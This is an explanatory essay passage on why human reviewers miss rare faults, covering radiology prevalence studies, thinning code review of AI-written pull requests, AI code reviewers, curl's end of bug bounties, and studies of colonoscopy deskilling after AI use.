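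In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether this happens to experts at work by secretly adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a Boston hospital. They spread these over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Each added case went to one of fourteen radiologists. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half of the cases were cancers.

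| | In the clinic (about 1% cancers) | In the laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms on healthy women | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists in the clinic missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible. However, some of the mammograms were difficult and came from women whose cancer a radiologist had overlooked a year or two earlier. One of the researchers warned in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that the cases were not chosen to measure the hospital's overall performance.

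The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the proportion of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists would presumably have tried harder when they believed the patients were real. But a working clinic may also have more interruptions. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of rare cancers, because radiologists would get suspicious if a clinic had too many cancers, and a laboratory test with cancer in only 1% of cases would require thousands of healthy mammograms.

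A higher threshold explains part of the result. The figures in the table give a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. If the threshold alone had changed, the clinic's 30% miss rate should have come with false alarms on about 10% of healthy women, but the observed rate was 20%. However, there were only 50 healthy women, so the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 34%, and a change in threshold alone remains barely possible.

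The radiologists adjusted much less than signal detection theory would recommend. If the harm from each kind of error stays the same, the best threshold rises by

ln(99) ÷ d′

when the share of cancers falls from 50% to 1%, because there are then 99 healthy women for every one with cancer. With a d′ of 1.8, that is an increase of about 2.6 standard deviations. The radiologists' threshold rose by only about 0.4. If they had made the full adjustment from their laboratory threshold, they would have missed more than 90% of the cancers.

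### Higher thresholds and shorter searches

Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory in which people use two thresholds when they search an image. One is the amount of evidence they need before they call something a target. The other is how long they search before deciding there is nothing to find. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner.

A reader who dismisses a suspicious spot needs a reason to take weak evidence more seriously, but one who never looked at it needs to search for longer. Which cause matters more may also depend on the task. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the effect to activation thresholds. In the English screening data, readers sped up without a clear loss of sensitivity. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that experts lose little from a shorter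 search because they can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that an image is abnormal, and then look in the right places first.

Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifted the threshold considerably more when people were told after each answer whether it was right. People who answer "nothing there" almost every time, and are almost always told they are right, learn to keep giving that answer. Most expert reviewers get no immediate feedback, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much rarity affects them on the job. In one experiment on identifying cancerous blood cells, neither experts nor novices shifted their threshold significantly when they received no feedback.

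Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. In some tasks where people sort items into categories, they include more borderline items as clear examples become rarer. A reviewer of machine proposals might similarly start objecting to harmless details once serious faults become uncommon. But this effect has appeared mainly in sorting tasks, and Caruso and colleagues report that it does not reliably occur when people search images.

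Very few of the pooled experiments used targets rarer than 1%, although many real targets are. Mitroff and Biggs studied such rare targets in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using data from a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players were not professional screeners, and some rare items may have been harder to recognise. Even so, the result suggests that reviewers who are good at finding common faults can still miss unusual ones.

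### Ignoring warnings that are usually wrong

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous doses and combinations of drugs, and doctors can often override the warnings. Researchers use the term "alert fatigue" for people responding less to warnings because they have seen so many. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists it among the unintended consequences of medical AI. A doctor may override a warning because experience has shown that warnings of that kind are seldom useful, even though the term suggests tiredness.

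The share of warnings that doctors override doesn't show whether they are too tired to read them or have learned which kinds to distrust. If 90% of warnings are irrelevant, a doctor who overrides 90% of them could be making every decision correctly. A better measure would compare how often doctors override useful and useless warnings. If they have learned which kinds to distrust, they should override mostly useless ones. If they are too tired to read the warnings, they should override useful and useless ones at similar rates and do better after a rest, which would not change a well-founded distrust.

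A warning can be worth reading even if it is usually wrong. Suppose reading one takes a doctor a minute, and the harm it might prevent is 100 times as bad as losing that minute. Under the threshold rule in the first section, the doctor should read the warning if it has more than a 1 in 101 chance of being right. If 95% of warnings are false, each still has a 5% chance of being right, so a doctor who dismisses them unread for that reason would be making a mistake.

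Among unselected emergency patients, about 40% to 50% of AI alerts for bleeding in the brain are false, according to *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025). This is a reason to check an alert before treating anyone, but a radiologist who ignored an alert would miss a bleed about half the time.

### When a better machine makes fewer errors

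When a machine makes fewer errors, software that warns about them has a lower hit rate, just as the chemist in the first section did when good molecules were rarer. The software works as well as before, but users have more reason to ignore its warnings.

Reviewers will probably miss a larger share of the remaining faults as well. If an expert with the same miss rates as the Boston radiologists reviewed 10,000 proposals, they would miss 600 of 5,000 faults (12%) when half of the proposals were faulty, and 30 of 100 (30%) when 1% were. Users would be far safer with the better machine, even though the reviewer would miss a larger share of the faults. But the reviewer would catch one fault in every 143 proposals instead of one in every two or three, so each catch would take much more of the expert's time.

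As faults become rarer, the number missed falls only if faults decline faster than the miss rate rises. Figures from the baggage game show how the number missed could rise instead. Among 10,000 bags, an item that appears in 1% of bags and is missed 8% of the time would be missed 8 times. An item that appears in 0.15% of bags and is missed 73% of the time would be missed about 11 times. These calculations combine average miss rates with the frequencies at the edge of each group, so they show only that such an increase is possible.

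Tests in which faults are common also underestimate how many faults reviewers miss when faults are rare. A company that tested its experts on a set in which half the proposals were faulty would expect them to miss 12 of the 100 faults in the example, but they would miss 30. Evans and colleagues added known cases to the normal workload, and they suggest that hospitals could do this routinely to measure performance under real conditions.

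When an AI marks suspicious items, targets become more common among the marked items and rarer among the rest. If 10,000 mammograms include 80 cancers, an AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity marks 1,064 mammograms, of which 72 (about 7%) show cancer. The 8,936 unmarked mammograms contain the other 8 cancers, or about one in 1,100. A radiologist who learns to trust the marks therefore has good reason to expect no cancer in an unmarked image, and is more likely to miss one there. This may be one reason the Nottingham readers missed so many of the cancers that the AI had not marked.

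Reading times fit this explanation, though the effect is small. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review from November 2026, describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI shortened the average reading by 1.5 seconds. Readings were shorter only for X-rays where the AI had found nothing.

AI can counteract the prevalence effect on images that it marks correctly. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* recommends accurate marks as one way to reduce the effect. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) found that people missed fewer rare cancers overall, without raising more false alarms, if they searched each image before seeing the marks. Reading first gave radiologists little protection in the Milan experiment, but they were grading mammograms, while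 Kunar's participants were searching for rare cancers.

People also check a machine less carefully as it becomes more accurate. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), participants searched for letters with help from a mock AI that drew boxes around possible targets. As the researchers made the AI more accurate, participants did better overall but accepted more of its boxes around the wrong letter. Participants who noticed that a poor AI was unreliable searched more thoroughly and found more of the targets it had missed. However, *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) summarises research in which people relied more on automation as it improved, but still less than its reliability justified. A reviewer may therefore both reject too much good advice from an accurate machine and miss one of its rare mistakes.

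## What happens to review when machines produce more than experts can read?

AI now writes most of the code at some companies, and software reviewers have kept up mainly by approving more changes without comment and leaving more of the checking to automated tools. It is harder to tell whether more faults get through, because the usual quality measures count only the faults somebody notices.

### What code review checks

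A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which shows the lines to add and remove and describes their purpose. Automated tests usually run first. One or more colleagues then read the changes, comment on particular lines, and either approve the request or ask for revisions. After approval, someone merges the change into the main program.

Reviewers check whether the code does what it should, including in unusual cases, and whether it breaks anything elsewhere. They also ask whether the change repeats existing code, follows the team's conventions, and is needed. Tests answer some of these questions, but no test can show that a design will be hard to maintain in two years. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, point out that review also trains junior programmers and spreads knowledge of the program through the team.

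Code review used to be much more elaborate. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM introduced formal inspections, in which a moderator led a small team through the code with a checklist. Fagan reported that these teams could find up to 80% of errors before testing began. Later research found that reviewers discovered most defects while preparing alone, so the meetings added little. Open-source projects also showed that volunteers could review code by email. By the 2010s a review usually took between a few hours and a day.

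### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company through 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of coding tools. It reached the target in the tenth month, by which time about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

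Compared with their early 2025 levels, the company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times as many, while the people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times as many. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The other human reviews were approvals without a written comment. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

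The total tripled, so these percentages don't directly show how much reviewing people did. The table converts them into amounts, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Without a written human comment | 61 | 245 | 4.0 times |
| With no human review at all | 11 | 99 | 9.0 times |

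Pull requests with a written human comment grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, so the number per reviewer rose to just 1.1 times its earlier level. Most of the additional pull requests went through without a human comment. Direct counts show the same pattern. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

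The calculation assumes that all the figures start from the same period. He and colleagues measured the growth in volume from January to April 2025 but did not date the starting shares, which also include pull requests that the company never merged. Their figures for merged changes alone give a worse result. The share of merged changes with a written human comment fell from a peak of about 48% before the mandate to 21% at the end. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. These figures imply that commented reviews per reviewer fell by about 16% and that the number of changes merged without a human comment grew 4.4 times. Starting from the peak exaggerates the decline, so the true change is probably between the two results.

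Three commented reviews a month is far fewer than a person could manage, so the limit may have been the time reviewers were willing or able to take from their own coding. Reviewers who approved code without comment may still have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or seen that an automated reviewer had already raised the same points.

Delays across the whole company shrank in 2026 because fewer changes went through careful review, not because careful review got faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

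### Is the same thing happening elsewhere?

A company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target is unusual, but developers elsewhere describe similar pressure. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company and interviewed 24 others. Among those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier. Asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only 9% of those invited took part, and people who were struggling with reviews may have been more likely to answer.

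AI can also make each review harder. Reviewers used to check a colleague's work less closely if the colleague had a good record, so they could focus on work that was more likely to have faults. One interviewee said this no longer worked because nobody could tell how much of a pull request the colleague had written or checked.

Some authors now submit code that they haven't read. In the survey, 49% of developers said it had become more common for authors to be unable to explain their changes, and 26% said it had become less common. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of online discussions, quotes a reviewer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". If author and reviewer each catch half of the faults independently, a quarter get through, but if only the reviewer checks the code, half do.

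*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research. About 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use got a review from someone other than the author. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, and below 30% for those from people who run fleets of agents. But only about 50% of those people's pull requests were reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI doesn't explain the whole gap. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% for the others. Overloaded reviewers may be giving less attention to all code, including code that people write themselves.

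Open-source data can also make agents' work look more neglected than it is. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests that agents had submitted to popular projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Of these, 61% received no review and AI alone reviewed 59% of the rest, so people reviewed about 16% of the total. But in projects where the sample included pull requests from both agents and people, people reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

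About 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on human-written work. Duma and colleagues counted nearly all the other comments as human review, including "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so the remaining comments don't show that anyone examined the code closely.

### Why flat revert rates don't show that quality held

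Developers can revert, or undo, a merged change that causes trouble. At the company that doubled its output, the share of changes reverted stayed flat while human review became thinner. He and his colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality but could not rule out some harm.

The revert rate depends on more than the number of faults:

share reverted = share faulty × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults that developers undo.

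If the share of faulty changes doubled from 4% to 8% while the share of faults that someone noticed fell from half to a quarter, the revert rate would not change. This is plausible because people who read less of the code may well notice fewer faults. Some faults also take a long time to appear, especially security holes and designs that are hard to extend.

Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. As developers used more AI, their bug-fix pull requests grew about 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes might have repaired older faults or new ones introduced by AI. To look for new faults, He and colleagues checked whether authors submitted a fix within a week of merging a change. They did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written changes than after others, but they also submitted new features 4.8 points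 more often, so the extra fixes may only show that these authors were busier. The test could not detect repairs by other people or faults that emerged after two weeks.

A constant revert rate also means that tripling the number of changes roughly triples the number of reverts. Even if each change was as good as before, the company's users probably encountered more faults in total.

### Can programmers recognise wrong code?

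*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's output breaks a given rule. Some researchers hope people can check short AI-written assertions instead of reading whole programs. The programmers saw a series of correct functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion was right.

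The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Treating a wrong assertion as the target gives a d′ of about 0.6, compared with about 1.4 for the Boston radiologists in their clinic. The programmers also tended to accept assertions. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and more experienced programmers did no better.

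The hardest example involved a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion looked plausible but kept repeats from the first list. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it would reject the correct answer, [1], because it required [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the error, although few people saw each version.

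If 100 out of 1,000 assertions were wrong, programmers with these success rates would reject 49 of the wrong ones, along with about 235 of the 900 correct ones. About 7% of the assertions they accepted would still be wrong, compared with 10% before review, and more than four in five of their rejections would be mistakes. The real result might be worse, because participants in the experiment saw about equal numbers of right and wrong assertions, and people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

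Even accurate explanations didn't help the programmers. When the explanation left out part of what the assertion required, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% with no explanation. That difference could be chance, but their confidence clearly rose.

The experiment is a limited guide to current practice. Its assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a newer model would make fewer mistakes, though perhaps subtler ones. A programmer at work can also run an assertion on a few examples. In a follow-up, ten other programmers thought aloud, and they usually looked for a failing example only after they suspected a mistake. Of the 12 judgements in which they used intuition, 7 were wrong.

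### Patches that pass the tests

Experienced maintainers, the people who decide what joins an open-source project, often object to code that passes automated tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for three well-known Python projects. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. After adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions, METR estimated that they would refuse to merge about half of the patches that passed. Some of those patches only had poor style, but others failed to solve the problem or broke other code.

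METR adjusted the scores because the maintainers were strict with human-written code too. It included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. If they accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR gave the model a score of 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. With only 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so the adjusted scores are also uncertain.

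The maintainers judged the average human patch to be about 90% of the way to an acceptable one, so many of the rejections probably concerned finishing touches. As with the chemists who reversed their own earlier decisions, it isn't clear which verdict was right. METR had no record of later failures to check the maintainers' decisions against, so we can't tell from the study whether the rejections reflected good judgement or high standards. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback.

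### Can automated reviewers fill the gap?

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 old pull requests from open-source projects, each with a known fault. Human reviewers had caught half of the faults before the merge, and people discovered the other half only afterwards. A fault counted as found if it appeared among the AI's five most important comments. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the faults that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those discovered later. It found 71.9% overall, compared with 47.7% for the best model about five months earlier.

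The AI reviewers found almost two thirds of the faults that the original review missed, which is impressive but doesn't show that AI finds more faults than people do in general. The researchers chose a mix in which the original reviewers had caught half the faults and missed the other half, so those reviewers' score was fixed at 50%. The test also leaves out faults that nobody has discovered. The AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on private company code, where spotting a fault more often requires knowledge of the rest of the project.

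The test measures sensitivity, but AI reviewers also raise unnecessary objections. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). The AI's suggestions may have been worse, or developers may have trusted them less. Yang and colleagues also describe a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to report more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they reported or save them time.

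A rough calculation shows how good automated review would have to be at the company that doubled its output. Suppose that a human review with written comments catches half of the faults and a silent approval catches none. Let a be the share of faults that an automated review finds and gets developers to fix. If human and automated reviewers miss faults independently, the share that gets through is

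before: (1 − 0.5 × 0.39) × (1 − 0.19a)

after: (1 − 0.5 × 0.21) × (1 − 0.84a).

If automated review caught about 15% of faults, the same share got through as before, despite the thinner human review. If it caught more, a smaller share got through. But the number of changes also grew 3.1 times. To keep the total number of faults from rising, automated review would have needed to catch about 90%, more than the best AI reviewer caught in the test.

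The result depends on several assumptions. Human reviewers may choose to comment on the riskiest changes, in which case the company lost less than the calculation implies. On the other hand, people and AI may overlook the same faults, and AI seems worse at finding faults that require knowledge of the wider project.

Automated review does not seem to have relieved reviewers of the work. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but those who used it for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. This may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

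### How curl responded to a flood of reports

Open-source maintainers face a further problem because anyone can send them work. From 2019, the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, paid outsiders who found security holes. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the payments would stop on 31 January 2026. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, invalid reports, many of them AI-generated, had overwhelmed the small security team.

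False security reports take a lot of work to dismiss. A maintainer has to establish that the reported vulnerability doesn't exist, because ignoring a true report could leave every user exposed. AI has made such reports very cheap to write. If a valid report earned $500 and a speculative one cost $1 to produce, a sender would profit as long as more than one report in 500 was valid, but the maintainers would have to investigate all of them.

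Stenberg had tried other remedies first. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat, and the project still threatens to "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time.

A ban on all AI-assisted reports would have excluded good ones. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Ending the payments is aimed at the motive for sending careless reports, whatever tool the sender uses. If it deters careless senders more than careful ones, a larger share of reports will be valid and each hour of review will find more real faults. But some skilled researchers may also stop looking for security holes if nobody pays them.

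Other projects limit submissions directly. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub now lets maintainers disable pull requests or cap how many each user can have open. Some projects require contributors to disclose AI use, but contributors did so in only 0.4% of the pull requests in the study, so a disclosure rule alone is unlikely to stop many submissions.

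### More hypotheses than scientists can test

Scientists report a similar backlog. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech describe a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

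These are scientists' own impressions, and a longer backlog isn't necessarily bad. With more hypotheses to choose from, a laboratory could test better ones if its scientists can tell which are promising. In the D4 experiment, chemists choosing from a shortlist did hardly better than the computer's ranking. If scientists choose no better than that, a longer list of equally good ideas adds little until they can run more experiments.

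In theoretical computer science, the growing number of submissions puts pressure on the experts who referee papers. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, had 1,665 submissions on the public list for its 2027 edition in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two editions. The programme committee says, in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A machine-checked proof can spare referees some of the work of checking correctness, but they still have to decide whether the result is worth presenting.

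The committee allows both authors and referees to use AI but limits each author to five submissions. It also publishes submissions with their authors' names, so a careless paper can damage its author's reputation even if the conference rejects it. Each submission must include a video of an author explaining the work, which is easy for someone who understands the paper but hard for anyone who has submitted a proof they can't follow.

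## Do experts lose skill when AI does part of their work?

Limiting submissions gives reviewers more time, but they also need the skill to judge what they receive. Many experts learned that skill by doing work that AI now does, and they may lose it if they stop practising. Beginners who work with AI from the start may never develop it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* treats this as a separate problem from deskilling. So far, the evidence that beginners learn less with AI is stronger than the evidence that experienced people get worse.

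### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more bowel cancer.

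*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared detection rates before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during the examination. The clinics were in a trial that switched the system on or off by date, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The study covered about three months before the change and about three months after it, leaving out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI arrived. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

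| | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

A lower detection rate doesn't necessarily mean less skill, because the rate also depends on the patients:

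detection rate = share of patients with an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one.

If 40% of the patients had adenomas throughout, the doctors went from finding one in 71% of those patients to finding one in 56%. But the share of all patients in whom doctors found an adenoma would have fallen by the same amount if the doctors had kept finding one in 71% of the patients who had them, and the share of patients with adenomas had dropped from 40% to about 32%.

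Budzyń and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a statistical model that adjusted for the patient's age and sex, alarm symptoms such as bleeding, and differences between doctors. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times their earlier level (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The later group included more men, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas. It was also slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which should have lowered the rate. The model only distinguished patients under 60 from older ones, so it may not have fully corrected for age.

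### Was AI the cause?

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. This allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload might have lowered the detection rate. However, the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies. If the doctors were doing these instead of screening ones, their total workload may have risen much less.

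The change in patients is harder to dismiss. Patients from the waiting lists may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture, and the researchers didn't know why 37% of all the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the suspension could have affected the result.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also objects that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether the trial had randomly allocated all the later patients to a day without AI. If staff could choose the day for some of them, the patients on days without AI may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues say the system switched itself on and off by date for diagnostic patients too, which would have made such selection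 harder but not impossible.

The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by 20%, almost exactly the same proportion as the detection rate. The fall was not statistically significant, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Like the previous criticism, this one is weaker than it looks, because the number of adenomas varies more from patient to patient, which makes chance harder to rule out. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. They were so rare that a 20% fall could easily have gone undetected, or the doctors may have been missing mainly small growths.

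Detection was also lower than expected when the AI was on. Budzyń and colleagues report that an earlier trial of the same system found it raised detection by about 20%. If the doctors had kept their skills and the patients had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been about 34%. It was 25.3%, lower than before the clinics had any AI. So either the AI hardly helped, or something reduced detection both with and without it. A change in patients would explain such a reduction, and so would doctors searching less carefully whether or not the AI was on.

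The detection rate also fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women did about a quarter of the colonoscopies but accounted for roughly two thirds of the overall fall. Something that happened to a few doctors or at one clinic could therefore have caused much of the result.

Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues had deliberately chosen a short period, arguing that experienced doctors' skills would hardly change within it for reasons other than AI. But if those skills are so stable, it is surprising that three months with AI would erode them, so a change of habit seems more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when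 they had AI. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marks could search less thoroughly without having lost the ability to search well.

In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors shift their effort when a tool reliably does part of the task. For example, doctors may spend less time scanning each frame and more time making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. This shift is harmless while the AI works but becomes dangerous if nobody keeps up the skills needed when it fails. In its reply to these and other critics, the Polish team described its work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for clinical trials to test whether the effect is real.

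### Later studies in Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

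| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after working with AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A lasting effect as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely, at least for polyps of this size. If AI mainly makes doctors miss smaller polyps, the Norwegian measure would not show it.

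The two results don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of ability. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI while they had it. They may have paid little attention to it and so had little chance to become dependent on it.

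The Norwegian trial is less informative about beginners. The inexperienced doctors' colonoscopies in the last phase took place an average of 17 months after those in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden any loss of skill. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A comparison group that trained without AI would have shown whether AI slowed their learning.

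Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. The study ran much longer than the Polish one, but this also gave the doctors more time to improve for other reasons. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the study covered one hospital and that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI.

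*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But doctors should rarely overlook a large tumour, so the two groups of patients may instead have differed despite the researchers' matching. If the letter is right, a doctor using AI could keep a good detection rate while missing the growths that matter most.

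Relying on automation for longer may do more damage to skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. When their firm removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. No study of AI has yet covered such a long period.

### How AI can raise detection and still reduce skill

COLO-DETECT, a trial in 12 English hospitals, randomly assigned 2,032 patients to colonoscopy with or without AI (Seager, Sharp and colleagues, *Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius*). Doctors found an average of 1.56 adenomas per colonoscopy with AI and 1.21 without it. The adjusted difference was 0.36 (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.57). Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Some studies found no benefit,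 including one at Zhou's hospital.

These trials compare doctors with and without AI during the same period. The Polish study compares doctors without AI at two different times. Both could be right, because the benefit of introducing AI is

(rate with AI − rate without AI now) − (rate without AI before − rate without AI now).

A trial measures how much AI improves detection, and a deskilling study measures how much unaided detection falls after AI is introduced. In Poland, detection was about 3 points higher with AI than without it, a difference that could easily be chance, and unaided detection fell by 6 points. On those figures, detection with AI was 3 points lower than detection before the clinics introduced AI.

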